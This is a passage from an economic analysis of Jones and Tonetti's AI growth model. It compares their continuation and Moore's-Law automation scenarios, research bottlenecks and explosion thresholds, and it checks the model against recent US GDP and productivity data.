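| 0.3 | 0.85 percent | 0.57 | 1.3 percent |
| 0.3 | 4 percent | 2.07 | Explosive |

The third row is the continuation scenario, whose Φ is 0.98 here instead of 0.95 only because the formula is approximate. That difference roughly doubles the long-run growth rate, so the 19 percent figure means very little as a prediction.

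Halving the automation rate would lower long-run growth to 1.3 percent, slower than today's. The finding that growth accelerates at all therefore depends on ChatGPT's estimate of how fast machines took over tasks.

Revisions to the draft have already moved its calibration across the threshold once. In January, when σ was 0.5, Jones and Tonetti described their calibration as past the threshold, and by March the continuation scenario was just below it. Yet the projected gain in income after 40 years, relative to constant growth, fell only from 19 percent to 13 percent. Bayesian Investor reports a σ of 0.2 from the July version, which alone would lower Φ to about 0.88. But the same post puts the automation rate at roughly 2 percent, and the two figures together give a Φ of exactly one.

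Much of the continuation scenario's eventual acceleration has little to do with AI. The numerator of the fraction is 2.9 percent a year, while labor-augmenting growth since 1950 was 2.3 percent. The 0.6-point difference is the annual drag from everything else that affects productivity. In the simulations, Jones and Tonetti let this drag fade slowly to zero, which raises growth even if machines improve no faster than before. If the drag only reflects an overestimated automation rate, the numerator should be 2.3 percent, which lowers Φ to about 0.77 and long-run growth to 3.3 percent.

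λ and ϕ are in the exact formula but not in the approximation. If ideas were harder to find than Jones and Tonetti assume, there would have been fewer of them, but each would have had to improve machines more to produce the same historical record, and these two effects cancel. A wrong estimate of ϕ for the past therefore makes little difference, but a change in ϕ from now on would matter.

### Coey's objections

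Such a change is one of the possibilities Coey raised in March 2026 in response to the January draft. AI would raise ϕ by helping researchers find and combine earlier work, and λ by helping them choose experiments. In the continuation scenario, raising ϕ from −2 to just −1.86, or λ from 1 to just 1.05, would be enough to cross the threshold.

If ϕ rose further, to −1, Φ would be 1.43, and the rough formula would still put the explosion about 116 years away, assuming growth starts at 2 percent. Growth would pick up before then, but changing ϕ alone doesn't produce the dramatic growth that AI optimists expect in the 2030s.

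Coey's objection to the single stock of ideas seems more serious. In the model, a better way to train AI and a better combine harvester count as the same kind of idea. Both improve machines throughout the economy, which raises output and then research spending. An AI system that helps design its successor skips most of these steps, because the improvement goes straight back into AI research. Coey suggests tracking several stocks of ideas, each with a different effect on output.

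The calibration partly answers Coey's related objection that firms would aim research at bottlenecks. Firms had the same incentive in the past, so the fitted numbers already reflect how well they responded. The objection is stronger if AI makes research easier to aim, for example by letting a robotics company train one system on whatever task is scarcest.

Coey's digital workers would change the equation for each task to

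$$Y_i = \psi_{ki} K_i + \psi_{\ell i} L_i + \psi_{di} D_i$$

where D is digital labor and ψ_d is its productivity.

Digital labor is in effect a second kind of capital, because firms would accumulate it the same way. Adding it changes the results only if digital workers are good at different tasks from other machines. Growth rises slightly if they are good mainly at tasks that software was about to take over anyway, but firms would automate the remaining human work much faster if they are good at the tasks where machines have had the least advantage.

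If people and machines did bottleneck tasks together, as Coey also suggests, better machines would in effect raise θ_ℓ. Doubling θ_ℓ from 0.5 to 1 would raise the continuation scenario's Φ to about 1.12. An increase in people's productivity adds more to the feedback than the same increase in machines' productivity, because the weights in the formula are 1 for people and 0.57 for machines.

Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them, and offers no growth figures for the proposed model.

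### Linked research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with several research sectors. Progress in one sector can speed up research in another, which creates a technological feedback loop. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

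The links between sectors matter because they can let two sectors sustain an explosion that neither could sustain alone. As a made-up example, suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software leads to research that eventually improves software by another 0.7 percent, and that the same is true of chips. On its own, each loop dies out. But suppose a 1 percent improvement in either one also improves the other by 0.4 percent. If both improve by 1 percent, the next round improves each by 1.1 percent, and every later round is larger.

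In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. The Moore's-Law scenario takes about 40 years to reach the same point. Much of the difference arises because Davidson and colleagues allow AI to automate software research completely while people still do nearly all the work elsewhere, which Jones and Tonetti's single automation process rules out. The six years also exclude the time needed to automate software research.

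Returns to research may be much higher in computing than in the economy as a whole. The 18-fold rise in the research effort behind Moore's Law equals growth of roughly 7 percent a year over four decades, while transistor counts grew by 35 percent a year. Each 1 percent of growth in research effort therefore went with about 5 percent growth in transistor counts. If computers could do all the research on chips, 1 percent more computing power would eventually yield another 5 percent, which is far above the threshold. But they probably couldn't do all of it, because chip research also needs factories, test equipment and people.

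Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could, on its own, sustain accelerating progress once AI does AI research: about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology, and 80 percent for producing more chips. Forethought, a research organization, considers acceleration more likely still when all three loops operate. These odds are judgments, which the piece supports with qualitative arguments and forthcoming mathematical work.

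### Bottlenecks inside research

The main argument against a fast explosion is that research has weak links of its own. A new cancer drug, for example, needs a target, a compound that acts on it, and trials in animals and people. A faster search for compounds doesn't shorten the trials.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much faster a field would advance, for a fixed research budget, if AI took over more of its tasks or became better at them. In his main examples, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5, and a third of the budget goes to non-labor inputs such as equipment and materials. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of those non-labor tasks, and equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges still did the rest, progress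 would be 1.44 times as fast.

With the same numbers, the earlier formula for infinite productivity would give 1.5 instead of 2.25. The gain is larger here because a laboratory can put the money it saves on automated tasks toward the remaining ones.

Replacing people at more research tasks matters much more. The table gives the maximum speed-up if machines are infinitely productive at every task they do. The last column repeats the calculation with the lower elasticity that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

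| Share of current human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up at σ = 0.5 | Maximum speed-up at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| 25 percent | 4 | 2.7 |
| 50 percent | 9 | 4.8 |
| 90 percent | 225 | 48 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, AI has to take over at least about half of the research tasks humans do to make a field advance ten times as fast, however intelligent it is. At 0.3, it has to take over about 70 percent. Automating more than this minimum quickly reduces how productive the machines need to be. At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold speed-up requires machines about 100 times as productive as today's if they take over 60 percent of human tasks, and about ten times as productive if they take over 80 percent.

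How good the machines are still matters. If machines do half of all research tasks today and take over the rest without getting better on average, progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast.

The elasticity of 0.5 comes partly from a 2019 study by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The study measured how the contributions of research team members combine, so it is only indirect evidence about people and AI. Jones also points out that computers now take a minute to invert matrices that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

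AI's recent successes in science often cover only the start of a project. *AI in Research & Development*, a talk by Benjamin Jones at the San Francisco Fed (2026), gives the example of GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew. Someone still has to make each promising material, test it and find a use for it.

The boost to growth from a one-time speed-up in research also fades as ideas get harder to find. If research suddenly became ten times as productive in Jones and Tonetti's idea equation, while research spending kept growing by 3 percent a year, idea growth would jump from 1 percent a year to 10 percent, then fall back to about 3 percent within ten years. In the end there would be a little over twice as many ideas as without the speed-up, growing at the original rate. This calculation leaves out the extra research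 that higher output would pay for.

Benjamin Jones also describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks limit progress in each field of research and slow fields then limit growth in the economy. AI might transform pure mathematics or software, where nearly all the work is thinking, but speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly because they depend on experiments. The whole economy would then grow at closer to the pace of the slow fields.

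Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. This is compatible with Benjamin Jones's calculation, in which speed-ups become enormous once few tasks are left to humans. The disagreement is mainly about how soon that will happen outside software. AI can already do much of the coding and analysis in other fields, but experiments still need laboratories, materials and time. Software research will therefore probably reach that point well before most other research.

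Economists have not yet measured how strong the combined feedback is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) leaves for future work both estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback and measuring the return to research when an economy is not growing at a steady rate. That return is the one that would matter if AI research took off, and estimates from the past century of steady US growth may be a poor guide to it.

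## The two scenarios and their numbers

Jones and Tonetti start both simulations in 2020 and have produced three sets of results. The January 2026 draft had one calibration, fitted to the private business sector. The March draft added the Moore's-Law scenario. Version 0.5 of the paper followed in May, and the slides Jones showed at a Stanford reunion on May 1 have newer results for both scenarios.

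The slides give 13 percent growth in 2040 for the fast scenario. In July, Bayesian Investor quoted the same figure from the paper, so the slides and the latest draft probably share a calibration. If so, the May results use an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.2 and an automation rate of about 2 percent a year.

### What the scenarios share

The two scenarios are nearly the same model. In the March draft, Jones and Tonetti give them these values:

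| Input | Continuation | Moore's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution across tasks | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Yearly improvement of people at their tasks | 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Growth of the stock of ideas in 2020 | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Population growth | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Share of output invested in capital | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Yearly wear on capital | 5 percent | 5 percent |
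| Other productivity growth at the start | −0.6 percent | −0.6 percent |
| **Productivity gap** | **3.6 percent** | **9.5 percent** |
| **Gain in machine productivity from 1 percent more ideas** | **4.13 percent** | **9.96 percent** |
| **Starting stock of ideas** | **1.12** | **1.04** |
| **Starting level of other productivity** | **11.0** | **11.4** |

The two scenarios also share the research equation, the curve of machine advantage and the three possible endings. They differ only in the last four rows of the table. The first two of those rows describe the same change, because machines gain more from each idea when the gap is wider. The other two only set the starting point.

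A short calculation shows how much this one change does. Capital is worth 2.5 years of output at the start, so investing 20 percent of output adds 8 percent to it each year. After 5 percent wears out, capital grows by 3 percent. Capital's share of income is about 37 percent in the simulation. In the continuation scenario, output growth is therefore

$$0.371 \times (3 + 4.13) + 0.629 \times (1 + 0.5) - 0.6 = 3.0$$

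percent a year, or 2.0 percent per person. Replacing 4.13 with 9.96 gives 5.2 percent, or 4.2 percent per person. Those are the starting rates in the March draft, so faster machines account for the whole difference.

By the same calculation, research spending has to grow three times as fast as ideas to keep the growth of ideas steady. In the continuation scenario, spending grows by 3 percent and ideas by 1 percent, so the growth of ideas stays almost steady. In the Moore's-Law scenario, spending grows by 5.2 percent, so the growth of ideas speeds up from the first year.

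### How fast "Moore's Law" is here

In the scenario, machines' lead over people grows 9.5 percent a year, far slower than the roughly 35 percent that Jones (2025) gives for transistor counts. At these rates, over 30 years the lead multiplies by 17 and transistor counts by about 36,000.

If machines everywhere improved relative to people at 35 percent a year, the calculation above would give starting growth of almost 14 percent per person. The phrase "Moore's-Law Everywhere" in the title of the May graphs therefore exaggerates the scenario's assumption, which is closer to "computer manufacturing everywhere".

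The May slides don't give the gap used in the newer run, but growth now starts at 4.7 percent instead of 4.2, with a capital share of 38.2 percent. If the other inputs are unchanged, these figures imply a gap of 10 to 11 percent a year. That would be a modest increase, and still less than a third of the growth rate of transistor counts.

### The continuation scenario

Growth in the continuation scenario rises so slowly that people living through it might not notice. In the March draft, it goes from 2.0 percent in 2020 to 2.5 percent in 2075. Income per person is 3 percent above the constant-growth trend in 2040 and 13 percent above it in 2060. In the May slides, these gains are 4 and 15 percent.

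An income of $50,000 in 2020 would grow to about $111,000 by 2060 at a constant 2 percent. A 13 percent gain would raise that to $126,000, and a 15 percent gain would raise it to $128,000. These gains are equivalent to only six or seven years of growth at 2 percent.

Even these gains may be too large for their dates. If growth rises steadily from 2.0 percent in 2020 to 2.5 percent in 2075, income is only about 7 percent above trend in 2060 and reaches about 13 percent in the 2070s. The March draft's graphs label three later growth rates (2.2, 2.5 and 2.9 percent) and three income gains (3, 13 and 35 percent). These fit together well if the labels mark 2050, 2075 and 2100, but poorly if they mark 2040, 2060 and 2080. The January results fit 2040 and 2060, so Jones and Tonetti may have kept the old dates when they changed the graph. The May figures are rounded and could fit either set of dates.

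The acceleration also depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the 0.6-point yearly drag from other productivity fades to zero. If the drag were permanent and the capital share held steady, growth would stay at about 2 percent for decades, because research spending starts out in balance with the growth of ideas.

Nothing in the model explains why the drag should fade. Letting it fade is reasonable if it comes from worsening misallocation, which can't continue forever. But in that case, the continuation scenario is a forecast that misallocation, which is unrelated to AI, will stop getting worse and that automation will amplify the improvement. The scenario therefore provides very little evidence that AI will raise growth if AI only continues the automation of the past.

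### The Moore's-Law scenario

The fast scenario diverges from the trend almost immediately. The table gives annual growth in income per person, and that income as a multiple of what it would have been with constant 2 percent growth.

| Year | Growth, March | Growth, May | Income relative to trend, March | Income relative to trend, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.2 percent | 4.7 percent | 1 | 1 |
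| 2030 | 6.1 percent | 7.3 percent | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2040 | 9.6 percent | 13.0 percent | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 2050 | | | 7.4 | 23.5 |

Someone who earned $50,000 in 2020 would earn about $91,000 in 2050 under the trend, roughly $670,000 under the March run and $2.1 million under the May run.

Jones sums up these results by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly". "Slowly" fits the time it takes income to become infinite, but it is a strange description of the first 20 years, when income per person rises to about 3.6 times its starting level in the March run and 4.8 times in the May run. At 2 percent growth, the same gains would take 64 and 78 years.

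Bayesian Investor argues that the slow growth in Jones's results comes almost entirely from the low σ and little from the automation rate. The two scenarios test this directly, since they have the same σ in March. In 2040, income is 3 percent above trend in one and 140 percent above trend in the other. A low σ restrains growth in both, but how fast machines improve matters at least as much over the next few decades.

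### One decade of the fast case

The model's equations are simple enough to calculate the fast scenario from 2020 to 2030 by hand. The simplified calculation below uses the March inputs, holds capital's share of income at 37.1 percent, and reduces the drag from other productivity by 1 percent of its size each year. It gives growth of 6.1 percent in 2030, the same as the full simulation, and 9.8 percent in 2040, compared with 9.6 percent in the full simulation.

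The first change is in research spending, which grows faster than the 3 percent a year needed to keep ideas growing at a steady rate. As a result, the growth of ideas rises from 1.0 to 1.3 percent a year. By 2030 the economy has 12 percent more ideas than in 2020.

Those ideas make machines about 3.1 times as productive at their tasks over the decade, and people 6 percent more productive at theirs. Capital per worker also rises by about a third, because the economy invests a constant share of its rapidly growing output.

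Machines therefore become the cheaper option for more tasks. The share of tasks that people do falls from 20 percent to 14 percent. The automation rate begins at about 3 percent a year and passes 4 percent by 2030. (The March draft gives 4 percent as the starting rate, but that is hard to reconcile with starting growth of 4.2 percent and a steady capital share.)

These switches keep capital's share of income from collapsing. If firms had kept the 2020 division of tasks, while machines improved and capital accumulated just as quickly, tasks done by machines would have become so cheap that capital's share fell from 37 percent to about 2 percent. Further progress in machines would then have added almost nothing to growth. Because firms do switch tasks, the share holds steady and growth rises:

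| Contribution to output growth, in percentage points | 2020 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Better machines | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| More capital | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| More workers, and better ones | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Everything else | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Total output growth | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Growth per person | 4.2 | 6.1 |

The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

More than half of the increase comes from better machines, and most of the rest from additional capital. The larger economy in 2030 spends about 80 percent more on research than it did in 2020, which starts the next round. Growth takes a decade to rise by 2 points because ideas and capital accumulate gradually in each round.

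The scenario is also demanding. Within ten years, AI would have to take over almost a third of the tasks people still do, in care and construction as well as in offices, and firms would have to reorganize around the change without delay.

### Where the model stops applying

In the March draft, income in the Moore's-Law scenario becomes infinite before 2060 unless people keep doing some essential tasks forever. This is mathematically possible because each doubling of income takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years.

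The simulations follow this pattern fairly closely. In the March run, the time income would take to double at each year's growth rate falls from 16.5 years in 2020 to 11.4 in 2030 and 7.2 in 2040. If it keeps falling by about four years per decade, it reaches zero around 2057, which fits the stated date. The May slides don't give a date, but their doubling times for the same years are 14.7, 9.5 and 5.3 years, and the same extrapolation puts the explosion around 2053.

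No real economy will have infinite income, so the date isn't a prediction. By then, something the model leaves out, such as land, energy or raw materials, must have become important. Timothy Taylor points out in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) that AI won't create more land or natural resources.

Construction time is also missing, so investment becomes productive capital immediately. This matters little when output doubles every 35 years. At 50 percent growth, output doubles every 17 months, less time than it usually takes to build a large chip factory or power station.

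The simulation probably becomes unreliable well before the explosion, though there is no sharp boundary. Some fast-growing countries have matched its 2030 growth rates while catching up with richer ones. By 2050, income is rising so quickly that the results mostly reflect the equations. It is reasonable to take the first 15 or 20 years of the fast scenario fairly seriously and to read the rest as much faster growth until some other limit takes over.

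If people keep some essential tasks, income in the model has an upper limit. Suppose they keep 3 percent of tasks forever, machines do everything else at no cost, and all workers move to the remaining tasks. Income per person can then reach about 18 times its 2023 level with σ at 0.3, and about 12 times with σ at 0.2. In the May run, income in 2050 is about 43 times its 2020 level, which is possible only in the endings where automation continues to the last tasks.

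### What changed between January and May

The three sets of results differ in σ, in how many scenarios they include, and in how dramatic the fastest outcome is.

| | January draft | March draft | May slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 | Probably 0.2 |
| Scenarios | One | Two | Two |
| Continuation: growth in 2020 | 1.8 percent | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent |
| Continuation: later growth rates on the graph | 2.4, 3.1 and 4.3 percent | 2.2, 2.5 and 2.9 percent | 2.3, 2.6 and 3.0 percent |
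| Continuation: income above trend in 2040 | 4 percent | 3 percent | 4 percent |
| Continuation: income above trend in 2060 | 19 percent | 13 percent | 15 percent |
| Capital share in the vanishing-labor case | 37.0 percent | 37.1 percent | 38.2 percent |
| Moore's Law: growth in 2040 | | 9.6 percent | 13.0 percent |
| Moore's Law: income relative to trend in 2050 | | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

The numbers in the January column come from Jones's February slides, which present the January version's simulations. The 2040 and 2060 rows use the dates Jones and Tonetti give, although the March dates are in doubt.

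The January draft's main conclusion has held in every revision. If AI continues past automation, growth rises, and the gain in income is a few percent after 20 years and less than 20 percent after 40. This consistency is reassuring because σ fell from 0.5 to probably 0.2 across the revisions, but it is partly a result of the method. Each version has to reproduce the same 2 percent growth at the start, and the simulated economy can't move far from that rate in two decades unless the feedback is strong.

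In January, Jones and Tonetti wrote that growth would keep accelerating for at least 75 years and would eventually reach 5 percent or more in every case they considered. In the March version, they reduced the 75 years to 50 and no longer listed the 5 percent minimum among their findings. Growth in that version's continuation scenario is still only 2.9 percent at the last point labeled on the graph.

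The largest change was adding the fast scenario. In the January version, which Jones and Tonetti discussed at Princeton in February, even full automation took about two centuries to produce infinite income. Six weeks after that discussion, they had a calibration that reached it in 40 years. Much of the commentary on the paper predates the fast scenario. On March 11, Coey summarized the paper's message as 4 percent more output by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable after 2100. *The Slow Singularity*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, used the January numbers to reassure readers who feared they had only a short time to get rich before machines did everything. Both descriptions were fair at the time, but they now cover only the slower scenario.

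Growth in both scenarios became slightly faster in the revision from March to May, even though the lower σ on its own would have slowed it. Another input must also have changed and raised growth. The automation rate is a likely candidate, since it seems to have risen from 1.7 to about 2 percent.

In the fast scenario, this small revision raised income in 2050 from 7.4 times trend to more than 20. Income in that year is extremely sensitive because the economy is close to its explosion, which the revision moved from 2057 to 2053. The explosion date is fairly stable, and so is income in 2030, which went from 1.4 to 1.5 times trend. Estimates of 2050 income in this scenario could change by a large factor in the next draft.

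### Extremes and mixtures

Jones and Tonetti call the two scenarios extremes and expect a mix of both, but growth could fall outside them. Growth would be slower than in the continuation scenario if ChatGPT had overestimated past automation by half, or if AI mattered less than electricity and computers did. It would be faster than in the Moore's-Law scenario if general-purpose robots arrived around 2030, as Bayesian Investor expects.

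One way to mix the two scenarios is to assume that machines everywhere improve at an intermediate pace. With a productivity gap halfway between the two, about 6.5 percent a year, growth would start at 3.1 percent and the feedback strength would be about 1.5, well above the threshold for an explosion. Any gap above roughly 3.9 percent crosses that threshold, and the gap in the continuation scenario is only slightly smaller, at 3.6 percent. For the halfway case, the rough formula gives a delay of 65 years before the explosion. The true delay would probably be longer, because the formula also gives too early a date for the Moore's-Law scenario.

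Some tasks could follow the fast path while others stay on the slow one. Because of weak links, the result would be much closer to the continuation scenario. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for half of all income, and nothing else changed, output would rise by 35 percent in total with σ at 0.3, compared with 140 percent by 2040 in the Moore's-Law scenario. The gain would be larger if displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks, but it would still have a limit.

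Recent progress looks more like the uneven mix, since AI has advanced much faster in computer work than robots have in homes and on building sites. While that gap lasts, fast progress in half the economy is weak evidence for the fast scenario. Much stronger evidence would be machines starting to improve at computer-industry rates in the work that is now slowest to automate.

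## Why different futures look alike for decades

In Jones and Tonetti's paper, the three endings of the continuation scenario look the same for 75 years, until late this century. Other futures can be told apart sooner. Accelerating growth and constant 2 percent growth look alike only until about 2050. The continuation and Moore's-Law scenarios differ from their first year, and a few years of data could be enough to tell them apart.

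### The three endings

In the continuation scenario, income follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero. These outcomes differ only in how good machines are at the last few percent of tasks, which the economy takes generations to reach. At a constant automation rate of 1.7 percent a year, people would still do 5.6 percent of tasks in 2095.

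In the model's curve of machine advantage, the difference appears late. If people will keep 3 percent of tasks forever, machines are barely worse at the tasks firms are automating today than in the vanishing-labor case. Once people do only 5.6 percent of tasks, machines are about a tenth worse at the next task to be automated, a gap that roughly three years of progress would close. At 4 percent they are about a third worse, and at 3 percent they can't do the next task at all.

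If automation stays slow, two economists can disagree about whether machines will ever be able to do every task and still agree about growth for the rest of this century. In the Moore's-Law scenario, their disagreement matters much sooner. An extrapolation from the March draft's growth rates has people's share of tasks falling to 3 percent around 2050, and whether income then explodes depends on whether machines can take over the remaining tasks.

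### Telling 2.2 percent from 2.0

In the continuation scenario, income in 2040 is only 3 percent above the constant-growth trend. The straight line fitted to data up to 1929 predicted income in 1987 with an error of 5 percent, so the gain from AI would be smaller than the error in a very good long-run forecast.

Growth rates are no easier to compare, because they vary so much from year to year. Suppose that annual growth has a standard deviation of s, which means that it is typically about s points away from its long-run average. The average over n years then has a standard error of s/√n, roughly the amount by which chance alone would move it. A common rule treats a difference of d points as real once it reaches two standard errors, which takes

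$$n = \left(\frac{2s}{d}\right)^2$$

years. If s is 2 points, the waits are:

| Underlying growth rate | Years of data needed to tell it from 2.0 percent |
|---|---|
| 2.2 percent | 400 |
| 2.5 percent | 64 |
| 3.0 percent | 16 |
| 4.2 percent | 4 |

A standard deviation of two points is about right for the United States. In the official annual data, the standard deviation of GDP growth was about 2.3 points from 1950 to 2024 and about 1.7 points from 1990 to 2024. Telling 2.2 percent growth from 2.0 percent would take about 530 years with the first value and 290 years with the second. Telling 4.2 percent from 2.0 percent would take between two and five years.

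The calculation assumes that growth jumps to its new rate and stays there, that economists know the old rate exactly, and that growth in one year is unrelated to growth in the next. Even under these assumptions, if the underlying rate is 2.2 percent, the 400-year average has only about an even chance of passing the test. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about twice as long, which for a rate of 4.2 percent means about seven years instead of four.

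Growth in the continuation scenario keeps rising, from 2.0 to 2.5 percent over 55 years, which shortens the wait. If it continued to rise at that pace, economists who fitted a line to the yearly growth rates would need about 130 years of data, or until around 2150, to be confident of its slope.

The least realistic assumption is that growth in one year is unrelated to growth in the next, because productivity growth has moved in long swings. The Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* notes that productivity growth slowed by about 1.7 points a year in the 1970s and sped up by about 1.5 points in the mid-to-late 1990s, long before generative AI. Four years of growth at 4.2 percent would be good evidence that growth had risen, but economists would need other evidence to tell whether AI was responsible and whether the higher rate would last.

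### The fast scenario and the years since 2020

Both simulations start in 2020, so there are now almost seven years of real data to compare with them. In the March version of the Moore's-Law scenario, income per person rises by about 38 percent in that time.

Actual growth has been much slower. The Economic Policy Institute puts it at 2.4 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024 and 2.2 percent over the following year. Including the first three quarters of 2026, GDP has grown by about 17 or 18 percent since the end of 2019. Population has grown by a little over half a percent a year, so income per person is up by about 13 percent. Steady growth of 2 percent a year would have raised it by 14 percent. The shortfall from the fast scenario is nearly four standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

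This rules out the dates on the scenario's graphs, but not the scenario itself. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines throughout the economy begin improving at the computer industry's pace in the first year, so growth jumps from 2.0 to 4.2 percent at once. No such jump happened in 2020. The dates make more sense as years since the break, so "2030" means ten years after it. If the break came in 2027, growth would pass 6 percent around 2037, and income would become infinite in the mid-2060s.

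Reading the scenario this way makes it hard to disprove, since slow growth may only mean that the break hasn't started. A real break would probably also be gradual. If the productivity gap widened from 3.6 to 9.5 points over 15 years, growth would rise by about 0.15 points a year at first, and the same two-standard-error test would take about 14 years instead of four.

Recent productivity figures have encouraged people who think a break is under way. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported one expert's view that the gains from AI had started to arrive after productivity growth doubled in 2025. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses then rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

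One quarter of GDP data is very weak evidence. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows GDP growing at an annual rate of 0.1 percent in early 2025, 4 percent in the next quarter and 0.2 percent by the end of that year. Revisions are also large. In August, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent. By November, its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) had raised that figure to 2.2 percent, and had raised third-quarter growth to 4.3 percent from the 3.4 percent first estimated a month earlier.

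Productivity growth looks less unusual when averaged over longer periods. Output per hour grew by 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter and has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. Both rates are clearly above the 1.5 percent average of 2007 to 2019, but only slightly above the 2.2 percent average since 1947. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), attribute the recent pickup mostly to changes that came before generative AI spread. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the latest jump, and they expect AI to have large effects eventually.

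US manufacturing contrasts most clearly with the Moore's-Law scenario, in which machines improve rapidly in every part of the economy. Its output per hour has grown only 0.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, and fell slightly over the past year.

### How data centers can raise GDP without raising productivity

GDP includes the cost of a new data center as soon as a company builds it, whether or not its AI proves useful. When a company spends $1 billion on a data center, including $750 million for imported chips and other equipment, statisticians add $1 billion to investment and subtract $750 million for imports, so GDP rises by $250 million. If the builders would otherwise have been unemployed, hours worked rise along with output, so output per hour may not change. If they would otherwise have been building offices, most of the GDP gain disappears.

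The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates this effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, using the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports made up about 1 point of that, so the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Rising stock prices also made people wealthier and more willing to spend, which brought the total to about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 points.

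Some of the spending on AI has displaced other projects, because the economy was already close to full employment and interest rates rose. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023 and 2024 to 16.1 percent. Spending on new factories, adjusted for costs, fell by 22 percent over the past year.

Furman's estimate may be too low. Furman warns in *What If?* that the Fed model used in these simulations tends to produce small responses, partly because economists fitted it to calm periods. The estimate also leaves out any productivity gains from AI, which Furman thinks are beginning to appear but are still small and debatable.

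Even a 0.6 percent boost to GDP is enough to hide the acceleration in the continuation scenario. Spread over two or three years, it adds 0.2 to 0.3 points to annual growth, at least as much as the difference between 2.0 and 2.2 percent. The boost could also reverse. In Furman's simulation, if both the data-center boom and the stock gains ended, growth would fall by about half a point in the next year and a quarter point in the year after. Anyone watching only GDP would conclude that AI had sped up growth and then slowed it, even if AI's usefulness had not changed.

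Output per hour is a better guide than GDP, but it still rises when workers have more equipment, even if the equipment is no better than before. TFP growth leaves out that effect, so it comes closer to measuring what AI adds.

### Indicators that might move sooner

Four other measures could in principle reveal which path the economy is on before GDP does:

| Indicator | Continuation | Moore's Law | Latest US reading |
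|---|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 1.7 percent a year | 4 percent a year at the start | 1.7 percent a year, 2000 to 2023 |
| Capital share | Steady at about 37 percent | Steady at about 37 percent | 47 percent, counting everything that doesn't go to labor |
| Computers' share of income | Not reported | Not reported | About 3 percent |
| Investment | 20 percent of output | 20 percent of output | Five technology companies: about 2.4 percent of GDP in 2026 |

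The scenarios differ most in their automation rate, but nobody measures it regularly, and Jones and Tonetti's estimates stop in 2023. If people start with 19 percent of tasks, after five years they still do 17.5 percent at the slow rate and 15.6 percent at the fast rate. ChatGPT's estimates of this share could easily be off by more than that 2-point difference. Grading the same tasks in the same way every year would make a constant error matter much less, and would probably produce the most useful new statistic for telling the scenarios apart.

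The capital share is a poor early indicator of which scenario is under way, even though labor's share of output in nonfarm businesses has just fallen to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the baseline version of both scenarios, the capital share barely moves. It differs between them only near the end, once very few human tasks remain.

The low labor share may also have little to do with AI. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent over the past year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Strong demand or higher markups could explain that rise just as well as automation could. The Economic Policy Institute points out that the profit share of these companies rose by about 5 points between 2019 and the end of 2023, when supply problems let them raise prices. It then fell by 2 points over the next two years, while AI was spreading.

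Computers' share of income is still about 3 percent, according to Recall's machine-written summary of a talk Jones gave in May. A lasting rise would suggest that firms were giving computers new tasks faster than computing was getting cheaper. A rise of only a few years would be weak evidence of this, since one also occurred during the dot-com boom.

Investment responds first, because companies have to build data centers before they can sell the services that run in them. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out this early response because it fixes investment at 20 percent of output in both scenarios. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) instead ask how productive AI would have to become for the spending to pay off.

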